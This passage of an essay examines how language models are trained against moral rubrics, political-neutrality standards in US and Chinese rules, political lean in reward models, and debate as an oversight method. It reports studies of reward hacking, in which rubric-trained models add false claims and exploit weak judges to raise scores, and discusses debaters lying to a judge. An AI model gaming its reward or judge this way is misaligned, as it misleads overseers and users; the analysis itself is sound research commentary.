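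The rubrics still reflect a view of how people should reason. A philosopher who believes that the duty to turn back has no exceptions would lose 3 points for saying so. The choice of considerations also depends on who the experts were, and 83% of them came from the United States, Britain or Canada. A panel recruited mostly in other countries might have given more points to family duty or religious obligation, for example.

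### Training on the philosophers' criteria

The benchmark's designers meant it for evaluation, but its criteria can also serve as a reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, used the benchmark to train two models. Calling GPT-5 to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they had GPT-5 judge a sample and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, to imitate its verdicts. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 87.07% of the time on the public set of ordinary dilemmas, but only 69.21% on the theory set, where a model must reason within a named moral theory.

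Training with DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rubric score on the public set from 0.37 to 0.67. Plain GRPO raised it to 0.54. Zhang and colleagues do not name a separate judge for these final scores, so part of the gain may come from answers that the small judge overrates.

Their reward formula also changed what the philosophers' weights meant, even if no criterion was revised. The reward is the share of positive points an answer earned minus the share of negative points it incurred. In the Himalayan rubric, the 18 positive criteria add up to 45 points and the two negative ones to 6. The expert gave a clear conclusion and a categorical claim a weight of three each, presumably thinking them about equally important. But the conclusion would add 3/45, or about 0.07, while the claim would subtract 3/6, or 0.5, so the claim would count seven and a half times as much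 in training.

Zhang and colleagues expected moral questions to suit a training method that preserves variety, because these questions have several defensible answers. Their variety-preserving method scored 0.60 on the public set with the same model, better than plain GRPO but worse than DAPO. They then mapped 500 high-scoring answers per question by similarity of meaning. In the six cases they show, the moral answers clustered more tightly than the answers to mathematics problems, where several solution strategies can score equally well. In another example, a brand wants a fashion blogger to praise a poor dress in exchange for career opportunities. All six sampled answers, from three training methods, recommended writing an honest but constructive review and talking to the brand privately.

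They suggest that good moral reasoning clusters around a limited number of ethically appropriate frameworks. That is possible, and the advice to the blogger is sensible, but answers optimised for the same criteria will also resemble one another, whatever those criteria are. Rubric B might produce just as tight a cluster around "move him" as rubric A would around "let him stay". Separating the two explanations would require training on reversed weights and comparing the results, which this study did not do. The rise from 0.37 to 0.67 is good evidence that trainers can optimise a moral rubric, but it would look the same if the rubric were wrong.

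### Higher scores and worse answers

A model can also satisfy a sensible rubric in ways the rubric's author would dislike. The clearest evidence comes from medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong judge, then asked three frontier models to compare its answers from before and after training. When the three models could see the rubric, they preferred the trained answers on 85.8% of the questions, but without it they preferred the original answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

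The likely reason is that it is much easier to list what an answer should include than everything that might be wrong with it. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded including something. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. In *MoReBench*, fewer than one criterion in ten carries a negative weight, so a model trained on it could plausibly learn to add too many considerations in the same way. One weakness of the comparison is that all three judges were language models, which may share a bias against long answers.

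A weak judge makes matters worse. Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Among the medical criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, the share that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Often the criterion had two requirements and the judge gave credit when the answer met only one. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their model and to score its medical answers, so their relative gain of up to 31% on the medical benchmark is less secure than their 7% gain on a multiple-choice science test.

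*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each group of answers on a random selection of the criteria, so that the model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. This may well reduce the gaming, but it would help a trainer using rubric A as much as one using rubric B.

### When models write the rubrics

Having someone else write a key from scratch can show whether it depends on its author. Zhu and Lazar (2026) did this in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* by having language models write a rubric for each of the benchmark's dilemmas, as the philosophers had. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, rubrics from three frontier models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the human rubrics. Even LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81.2%.

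So there is a lot of agreement about which considerations bear on a case. However, the models provide weak independent evidence of this because they learned about ethics from human writing, just as encyclopaedias that repeated the Burdenko report were not independent evidence about Katyn. The comparison also used the humans' weights, so it cannot show whether a model starting from scratch would have weighed the considerations in the same way.

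The models' rubrics contained many points that the philosophers had left out. In 100 dilemmas that Zhu and Lazar chose to favour the philosophers, points found only in the models' rubrics outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' by 2.26 to 1. Many of the models' extra points were about how to frame a problem or connect the reasoning to a conclusion. Zhu and Lazar grant that one could deny that these are moral considerations.

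They also checked the human-written criteria against the benchmark's instruction that a criterion should fit most good answers, not just one line of argument. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the criteria as breaking this rule. After it rewrote them and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the models' average score for the same answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality better than the original scores implied. They are right that a low score means little if the criterion required one particular argument against its author's instructions. But general criteria are also easier to meet. The small model Gemma 3 4B met 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten positive criteria, while the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 met 3,956. The two models may reason about equally well, but it seems at least as likely that the rewritten criteria no longer distinguish them. A model trained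 on these criteria might have little left to learn once it had learned to mention the obvious points.

### Five moral theories and one training method

The benchmark's theory set addresses symmetry more directly. It has 150 dilemmas, each with a rubric that follows one of five moral theories. Under act utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Under Kantian deontology, it is wrong to act on a principle that one could not consistently want everyone to follow. In virtue ethics, the right act is what a person of good character would do. The other two theories base morality on agreement. Thomas Scanlon's contractualism is based on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and David Gauthier's contractarianism on rules that self-interested bargainers would accept.

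These theories sometimes give conflicting advice, and when they do, at most one can be right. If it took equal effort to train a model towards each, nothing in the training would favour the true one. Zhang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the theory set from 0.45 to 0.76, but they report only a combined score for all the theories, on the set where their judge was least reliable. They also list care ethics and justice as fairness among the five theories in place of Scanlon's and Gauthier's, though this may just be a slip in the description. *MoralReason* (2025) comes closer to testing whether the effort is equal. It used GRPO in three separate runs to train a model towards utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, rewarding the model for choosing the theory's preferred action and for using the theory's vocabulary. The algorithm did not have to change between theories.

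Models score better on some ethical theories than on others. Before any of this training, the models in *MoReBench* averaged 65.9% on Kantian rubrics and 64.8% on utilitarian ones, but 58.0% on virtue ethics and 56.7% on Gauthier's theory. The benchmark's designers suggest that the first two may score higher because they are more common in academic writing, or because earlier training on human preferences favoured them. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, found a different imbalance when human raters supplied the reward. The raters rewarded actions that looked heroic even when they did not lead to the best outcome, and the car that was meant to learn utilitarian behaviour learned to favour those actions.

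A utilitarian would say that the raters made a mistake, while a critic of utilitarianism would say that they noticed something the theory leaves out. The models may have scored higher on Kantian and utilitarian rubrics only because those theories were familiar to them, and the car learned what appealed to its raters. Neither familiarity nor appeal is strong evidence that a theory is true.

### Is there a right set of weights?

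Moral realists think that moral questions have correct answers. *Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) defines the view as holding that people who make moral judgements are trying to report facts, and that some of those facts exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* gives the example of slavery, whose wrongness seems to be more than a matter of taste or social practice. If moral realists are right, one of the two rubrics for the care-home question could be mistaken, and its author could find that out.

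Some moral realists also expect people to learn what is right. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan, 2019) describes the philosopher Michael Smith's argument that moral debate has tended to bring people's views closer together, so present disagreements will probably shrink too, provided that everyone is rational and fully informed. Smith thinks the best explanation for this convergence is that there are moral facts that people can discover. If he is right, moral inquiry has a truth-favouring asymmetry in the long run, and expert rubrics should gradually improve.

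Hassan disputes the argument because, as the word "arational" in his title suggests, people can come to agree for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. If a conquering army imposes its morality on a region, opinions there will converge without anyone having discovered anything about morality. The objection is also serious for training, because a reward can make chatbots' answers converge whether or not they are correct.

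Disagreement alone does not refute realism. The kind that poses a problem for realists is what Hassan calls fundamental disagreement, which would persist even if both sides were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. Some realists reply that real disputes are rarely like this, because the parties share the same values and differ over something else. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* answers that people don't agree on moral values as much as this reply requires. Sneddon (2009) sets out a familiar comparison with science, in which researchers from very different cultures can usually agree on an explanation, while people who discuss ethics often can't. Singh notes that moral philosophers too have long disagreed about general theories and particular questions such as abortion, and people with this training wrote the benchmark's rubrics.

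Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of the kind realists have in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* names several varieties of anti-realism. Nihilists think that nothing is really right or wrong, so no set of weights could be correct. Relativists think a rubric could be correct relative to one society's standards and incorrect relative to another's. Constructivists tie moral truth to what people would accept under suitable conditions, and expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes. Any of them can still prefer rubric A or rubric B. An expressivist may care intensely about the father's freedom and can criticise whoever wrote rubric B for being misinformed or inconsistent, though not for misreading an independent moral fact.

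Trainers can't wait for philosophers to agree. The pluralist response is to require a sound procedure and accept more than one conclusion. The model should find the relevant considerations, weigh them openly and reach a verdict that follows from its stated reasoning. *MoReBench* mostly takes this approach. One advantage is that people who disagree about the verdict can often agree on whether a reply overlooked somebody's interests.

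But a sound procedure can lead to a terrible conclusion. An eighteenth-century defender of slavery could have earned many of the points on a purely procedural rubric by listing everyone affected, weighing the plantation's profits against the slaves' suffering, and stating a clear conclusion that followed from his weights. The rule against controversial claims would not have prevented this. Reviewers applying it in Aristotle's Athens would probably have deleted a criterion that condemned slavery, since Aristotle himself defended it. The benchmark's designers seem to have seen the danger, because they let experts penalise conduct that they thought a model should always reject. This exception is sensible, and it brings the expert's own moral judgement back into the rubric.

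### What an outsider can check

Some parts of a moral argument pass the test of two distrustful parties, and factual premises pass it most easily. The care-home example assumed that the father would be less likely to fall in a care home, and a hostile researcher could check that against the records of similar patients. If the records showed that such people fall more often in care homes, "let him stay" would meet both criteria and score 1 under either rubric, and the experts who wrote rubrics A and B would find that they agreed about this case. Factual premises are worth checking first, because some disputes that look moral will turn out to be factual.

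Validity is also checkable, at least in principle. Consider this argument:

1. An adult of sound mind may decide where he lives, even at some risk to himself.
2. The father is an adult of sound mind.
3. So the father may decide where he lives, even at some risk to himself.

A doctor can assess the second premise, and another doctor can repeat the assessment. Once someone has written the argument in Lean, the kernel can confirm that the conclusion follows. It could also confirm an argument for moving him, which might start from the premise that a family may overrule a relative who is in serious danger. If the two conclusions conflict, at least one argument has a false premise, but the kernel's check doesn't show which.

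Most moral advice also comes as ordinary prose, so somebody has to decide which premises it relies on before a kernel can check it. Zhu and Lazar say there is still no formal method for checking the logical validity of a model's moral answers. The trouble Bastounis and colleagues found in translating mathematical prose is likely to be worse here, because advisers leave out the premises they consider obvious, and these are often the ones in dispute.

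Consistency is easier to turn into a check. A trainer can ask the same question about a mother instead of a father and see whether the advice changes. If the model advises the daughter to let her father stay but to move her mother, it should be able to name a relevant difference between them. If it can't, at least one of the answers is wrong, and a rival can repeat the test without accepting anybody's moral theory. The test works best with details that nearly everyone considers irrelevant. If the daughter had once promised her mother never to put her in a home, some people would say that the promise justifies different advice, and people would have to argue about whether it does.

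A reward for accurate premises, valid steps and consistent verdicts would make it harder for a model to learn many bad moral arguments. But a utilitarian and a Kantian could both earn the full reward and still give the daughter different advice.

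## Politics: neutrality standards and answers set by the state

A company can choose which philosophers to rely on when it trains a model on moral questions, but on political questions it may also have to satisfy a government. The US government has set truthfulness and neutrality requirements for the language models it buys, and the Chinese government has set requirements for the chatbots it lets the public use. These requirements change what a model learns only if someone turns them into scores for training.

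### From a rule to a reward

Suppose a rule requires neutral answers about taxation. A company writes 200 tax questions and gives a language model written instructions for grading each of its chatbot's replies as neutral or slanted. Passing requires 90% neutral replies, and the chatbot gets 82% (164 of 200). The company can leave the model's parameters unchanged and add a line to the system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede every conversation) or install a filter that blocks certain replies. Or it can train the chatbot with GRPO until it passes, using the grader's scores as the reward. The grader is then a verifier, and its instructions define "neutral".

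The person who wrote the rule may have had no part in any of this. If the rule is vague, the answer key comes from whoever wrote the grader's instructions, or from an official who later complains about particular answers. A 90% pass mark also lets the chatbot fail 20 questions and still pass, even if those are the only 20 about inheritance tax.

### What the American texts require

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires a model to be a nonpartisan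 tool that does not manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Some of the order's complaints concern facts that anyone can check. One AI model changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in its images, and portraits from the time show what they looked like. Other parts of the order are harder to apply. It treats the use of concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI. Researchers can send employers matched applications to test whether applicants with typically Black names get fewer replies. Whether a gap in replies amounts to systemic racism depends on a definition, as the question of genocide did with Katyn. An official could therefore object to a model's use of the term even if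 the model reported the gap accurately.

Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, argues that the administration's idea of neutrality is itself partisan, because it treats attempts to reduce bias as interference with the truth. Her best example is an algorithm that American hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. It predicted what patients would cost, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Correcting this would have nearly tripled the share of Black patients who got extra support. The algorithm may have predicted costs quite accurately. The mistake was to let cost stand for illness, much as a trainer might let two years of unemployment figures stand for a successful reform, and a demand for accuracy alone would not have exposed it. (The order's contract terms cover language models, so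 they would not apply to this algorithm.)

The neutrality principle is also milder than it first looks. Vendors can meet the order's demand for openness about ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results, so a model with a visible slant might comply. The principle forbids only judgments that developers encode intentionally. An unintended slant would be a problem under the truth-seeking principle if it led to false answers, but it seems unlikely to break the neutrality principle as written.

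### Who judges compliance

In memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, told agencies how to apply the principles. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), quotes the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It makes each agency responsible for deciding whether a model complies, mostly from the vendor's own documents. Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or system, user guides, and a channel for reporting bad outputs. An agency can also ask for system prompts, details of content filters, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with any other government's rules, which could include China's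 or Colorado's.

OMB prescribed no test questions, grader or pass mark, so two agencies could read the same documents and reach opposite conclusions without either being able to point to a mistake by the other. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The Department of Energy implemented the memorandum in May 2026. Under its *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), only contracting officers in the department and its nuclear security agency can say definitively how acquisition letters affect their contracts. The OMB rules do not bind national security systems, and they lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

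The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has been trying to write a standard clause. An early draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all AI capabilities. LexBlog reports that it let the government test a system for bias and truthfulness at any time without disclosing its methods, and end the contract if the system failed. A contractor could not rerun a secret test to check whether the result was fair. Because it would not know which answers counted, it would also have a reason to train its model to avoid anything an official might dislike.

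The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that two informal drafts, in January and March, preceded the revised version of 17 June. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) presents that version as a draft for comment before any further action. According to PilieroMazza, another law firm, the new clause applies only where a language model processes government data, but its obligations are more detailed. PRIA's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* adds that a contractor who fails to fix a violation may lose the contract and owe part of the cost of removing the system.

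Companies still objected to the revised clause. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, counts more than 75 comments. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia warned that the clause would shut out open-weight models, which anyone can download, because their publishers may have no dealings with the government and could not meet the clause's terms. A contractors' coalition wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". These companies have an interest in lighter rules, but the objection about control is sound, because a reseller without access to a model's parameters can pass a complaint along but cannot train the model to answer differently.

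The Pentagon's guidance is more specific about procedure. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memorandum of 20 October 2026 with template contract language that each part of the department may adapt. MeriTalk reports that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output may break the principles. Compliance is a material term of the contract, so the department can act against a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. Fifteen business days is enough to change a system prompt but usually too little to retrain and retest a large model, though the deadline is for a response, which may not have to be a finished repair.

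In a dispute, the agency buying the model decides first. A contractor that loses its contract can appeal to a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims, as in other federal contract disputes, and a judge might then have to rule on what "truthful" meant. Outsiders have less recourse because the executive order creates no rights enforceable against the government. If the White House disputed an official jobs figure, a contracting officer would have to decide whether a model that reported the figure was truthful, and the order does not specify whose figure to use.

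### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, has proposed a policy that would reach far beyond government contracts. In its July 2026 announcement, the FTC (2026) argues that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, quotes one of the proposal's examples, in which a developer secretly trains a model to alter factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".

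The National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* explains that "steering" would also cover configuring a system to avoid controversial topics or to limit the company's legal exposure. A company that did this would have to disclose it prominently, not just in its terms of service. Under the proposal, even if a chatbot seems neutral because it declines to take sides on abortion, its maker might have to warn users that it was not giving them the best answer it could.

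A group of State Attorneys General (2026) urged the FTC not to adopt the statement, arguing that it wrongly assumes AI models' outputs are inherently neutral and reliable. They are right to question that assumption, because every commercial chatbot is shaped by choices about training text, annotators and rewards, and there is no unsteered version whose answers could serve as the accurate baseline. An answer about the boiling point of water can be checked against the measured value, but on a disputed question the FTC would have to say what the undistorted answer was.

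Groups that disagree about much else objected to giving the commission that job. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the digital-rights group EFF, say in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not install itself as "the arbiter of truth". The libertarian Cato Institute used nearly the same phrase and warned of subjective rulings on what counts as "the best possible output".

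The proposal also targets state laws. The FTC contends that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to force companies to alter outputs for ideological ends, and that federal law overrides such a statute where the two conflict. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, finds little real argument for this and notes that Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) set a comment deadline of 31 July. It was still a proposal in September, according to Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'*.

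### China's question banks

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, along with more widely condemned material such as incitement to ethnic hatred. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model, and report it to the authorities.

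The numbers come from a technical standard, TC260-003, which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard of the same general design, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but providers have to pass a security assessment before they launch a chatbot that could influence public opinion, and the standard describes how to conduct one. The 2024 text sets these minimum tests:

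| Questions | Size of the bank | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test of the content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of replies acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last row matters most for training because without it, a company could pass by having its chatbot refuse every political question. The questions that a model should answer have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects, so the company needs acceptable replies on these as well as a list of forbidden ones. Under the standard, companies should also make content safety one of the main measures of a good output during training. To improve accuracy, they should bring answers closer to scientific common knowledge and "mainstream" understanding.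 A chemist in any country could check the scientific part, but the mainstream understanding of a subject like Tiananmen Square is whatever the state allows Chinese publishers to print.

Companies write the question banks themselves, and the pass marks allow some wrong answers. A category in the general bank can have as few as 20 of the 2,000 questions. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten from that category, and a model could fail all ten and lose only one percentage point. But the regulator also asks its own questions. An employee of a Chinese AI company told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that passing took months of guessing and adjusting, so the standard that company had to meet was the officials' unwritten judgment.

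Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models refused more often than the American ones even in English, where uncensored text is plentiful, which suggests that censored training text was not the only cause and that deliberate tuning contributed. The tested models are no longer current, but Qwen3 Max's answers about Taiwan are consistent with these results.

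The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The agency chose which answers to treat as correct, and Chinese officials would no doubt reject some of them. Refusals are better evidence in this respect, because both governments could count them and get the same number.

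### How far each government can reach

An American company that ignores Executive Order 14319 can still sell the same model to private customers. At worst, it loses its federal contracts and pays to have its system removed. A Chinese company whose chatbot fails the assessment cannot lawfully offer it to the public, and regulators can suspend a running service. The American content restrictions are vague and include a duty to admit uncertainty, while the Chinese ones prohibit specific political conclusions.

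State attorneys general, civil-liberties groups and some of the government's own suppliers have also filed objections to the American rules under their own names. Courts can hear challenges, and a new president could revoke the order in a day. A Chinese company that published a similar attack on "core socialist values" would risk breaking the rule it was criticising. Given these differences, calling both systems "state censorship of AI" would be misleading.

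However, the American safeguards lie mostly outside the standard itself. The words "truthful" and "neutral" do not themselves prevent an official from using them against an accurate answer. The FTC's proposal would extend a similar judgment to products the government does not buy.

### Reward models that learned facts and leaned left

The American order requires both truth and neutrality. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found reason to doubt that the two always go together in training. They trained reward models, the kind used in RLHF, to score true statements above false ones. The statements came from four datasets: questions that invite common misconceptions, claims about Wikipedia entries, school science, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models.

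Fulay and colleagues trained three sizes of Pythia, an open model, in twelve combinations of size and dataset. The trained models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score, and the gap usually grew with model size. If the cases were independent coin tosses, at least 11 would come out left only about 0.3% of the time (13/4,096). But all the models came from one family and scored the same pairs, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be if the cases were independent.

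Biased datasets could explain the lean. Fulay and colleagues searched for political content, found it in about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. The lean remained, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that openly political content caused it. But the people who compile a list of misconceptions still choose whose misconceptions to include, and a search for political keywords would not detect a lopsided choice.

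The models might also have learned stylistic cues. If false statements in the training data contained more negations, and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model could score right-leaning statements lower because of their negations. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. On the machine-written facts, it leaned the same way as the larger models, so style may well explain their lean on that dataset. On the other three datasets, its results showed no clear relation to those of the larger models.

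The pattern across topics does not fit well with a more political explanation of the leftward lean, that some true statements fit one party's positions better. The explanation is plausible for particular claims, such as that human activity is warming the planet, but if established science were driving the result, climate should have stood out. Instead, in the models trained on facts, climate statements added almost nothing to the general leftward lean, while statements about labour unions added the most, and the models favoured the right on taxes and the death penalty. Many political statements are also about what people should do, and a model cannot learn whether the rich should pay more tax from facts such as the boiling point of water.

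Later work supports parts of these readings without deciding between them. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts on the social network X only when users who usually disagree both find them helpful. Of the posts that users flagged as misleading, 2.3 times as many came from Republicans as from Democrats. This is evidence that American partisans differ in what they share, but it concerns people's posts, not the political opinions that Fulay and colleagues tested. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma preferred different values even after training on the same data. The Pythia models may likewise have picked up associations between "correct" and "left-leaning" from their original text, which the training on facts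 then brought out. That seems the most likely explanation, but nobody has shown it for these models, which are tiny by 2026 standards.

An agency that found a leftward lean in a vendor's model therefore could not conclude that the vendor had put it there on purpose or that the model's factual answers were wrong. It would have to look at the answers one by one.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure slant

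In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same request from opposite political sides, such as an essay defending each party's health policy. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both replies and judges whether they show equal depth, engagement and quality of evidence. It separately counts refusals and replies that acknowledge opposing views. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and ahead of GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. Anthropic's grading of its own product warrants some suspicion, though a rival's model scored higher and Anthropic released the prompts and instructions so that critics can rerun the test with another grader.

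Anthropic also describes using reinforcement learning to reward replies that show chosen character traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. The neutrality standard thus shapes the model through training, and a private company sets it, as the government does in China.

OpenAI's test, from October 2025, has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic worded five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal prompts drew more biased replies than strongly worded conservative ones.

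Anthropic's test assumes that the two requests in a pair deserve equally good replies, which is reasonable for health policy but doubtful if one request is to defend a falsehood. A chatbot that wrote two equally dishonest essays could still score well. OpenAI's test assumes that there is an objective reply that should stay much the same however the user words the question, and that the test's five faults cover every important departure from it. Both tests use language models as graders, which might mistake a mild lean for the centre if Fulay and colleagues' result carries over to them.

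One alternative is to ask people whether replies seem slanted. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge replies from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. Because the parties agreed, this is better evidence of perceived slant than complaints from either party alone. But readers can perceive a slant in an accurate reply, so their judgments do not show whether the models were wrong.

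### Should voters have to show photo ID?

The choice of standard matters most when a question mixes facts with values, as in the American argument over whether voters should have to show photo identification. Supporters say the requirement prevents fraud, and opponents say it stops eligible people from voting. Trainers might base the reward on expert consensus, equal treatment of both sides, or agreement across opposed groups, and each standard would favour a different answer.

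Expert consensus gives little support to the factual claims on either side. Cantoni and Pons (2021) compared US states over ten years and found that strict ID laws had no significant effect on overall turnout or on fraud. This is only one study, and others have found that the laws do keep some people without ID from voting, but researchers broadly agree that impersonation at polling stations is very rare. Rewarding a model for reporting this evidence would move it away from both parties' slogans. Experts have no comparable authority on how much inconvenience is acceptable for the sake of public confidence in elections. American academics are also mostly left of centre, so a Republican would have good reason to object if a panel of them decided that question.

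Trainers can avoid the panel by rewarding equal treatment. They ask for an essay on each side and reward the model if the essays are equally thorough. But the model could then earn the full reward by claiming widespread fraud in one essay and millions of lost votes in the other, whether or not either claim was true. If the trainers added a penalty for false claims, they would need an answer key for the facts, and the side with less evidence might get a shorter or more hedged essay, which would lower the reward for equal treatment.

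Agreement across opposed groups gives both parties a veto. Community Notes does this by predicting each rating of a note as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous user *u* tends to be, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. What remains, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal after the formula has allowed for viewpoint, and X shows the note if this number is high enough. A note that only one side likes gets most of its support through the last term and stays hidden.

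Applied to voter ID, this standard could reward a model more for endorsing a policy than for stating a well-supported fact. The Pew Research Center found in August 2025 that 95% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats favoured requiring photo ID. With groups of equal size, that is a shared level of 83%, plus or minus 12 points for viewpoint, so "yes, voters should show ID" would score very well. If, hypothetically, 80% of Democrats but only 30% of Republicans accept that voter impersonation is very rare, the shared level for that fact is 55%, plus or minus 25 points.

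Neither group can rig this result alone, so the standard is somewhat independent of authority. It does not favour truth when both groups share a mistake or when one of them rejects the evidence. Someone also has to choose the groups, and a government that picked two factions of its ruling party could report broad agreement on almost anything.

A trainer could use expert evidence to judge claims about the effects of voter ID laws, give equal treatment to the arguments about fairness, and leave the verdict to the user. Somebody would still have to decide which claims are factual and which are moral. "Photo ID laws suppress votes" is a factual claim if "suppress" means that fewer people vote, and a moral one if it means putting an unfair obstacle in someone's way. Republicans and Democrats could easily disagree about which meaning applies.

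## Debate before a judge

If trainers cannot agree on whether photo ID laws suppress votes, they can train without an answer key by having two models argue for opposite answers and letting a judge choose between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. The judge is the verifier, since the verdict determines which model earns the reward. Debate favours true answers only if judges choose the right side more often than the wrong one.

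### How a debate becomes a reward

Both debaters see the same question and take a few turns arguing for their own answers and attacking each other's. The judge, a person or another model, then picks a winner. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes training by self-play in a zero-sum game, where one debater gains what the other loses. Training reinforces the arguments that won. Self-play also made AlphaZero superhuman at Go, but there the rules determine the winner, so no judge is needed.

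Debate relies on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one model argues that German troops shot the officers at Katyn in 1941, and the other that the NKVD shot them in 1940. The second model points out that Lieutenant Wołk was on an NKVD list of prisoners leaving their camp in April 1940. The first could reply that the list records a transfer to a labour camp, where the Germans captured him a year later. The second then cites the aerial photographs, which show that the ground over the graves had changed before the Germans arrived. Each new lie gives the opponent another claim to check against the evidence.

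If the premise holds, debate favours the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) add that the two models must also have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them must be truthful. They find the last assumption particularly worrying, because the premise may hold only in some settings.

### Checking a long computation by asking about one step

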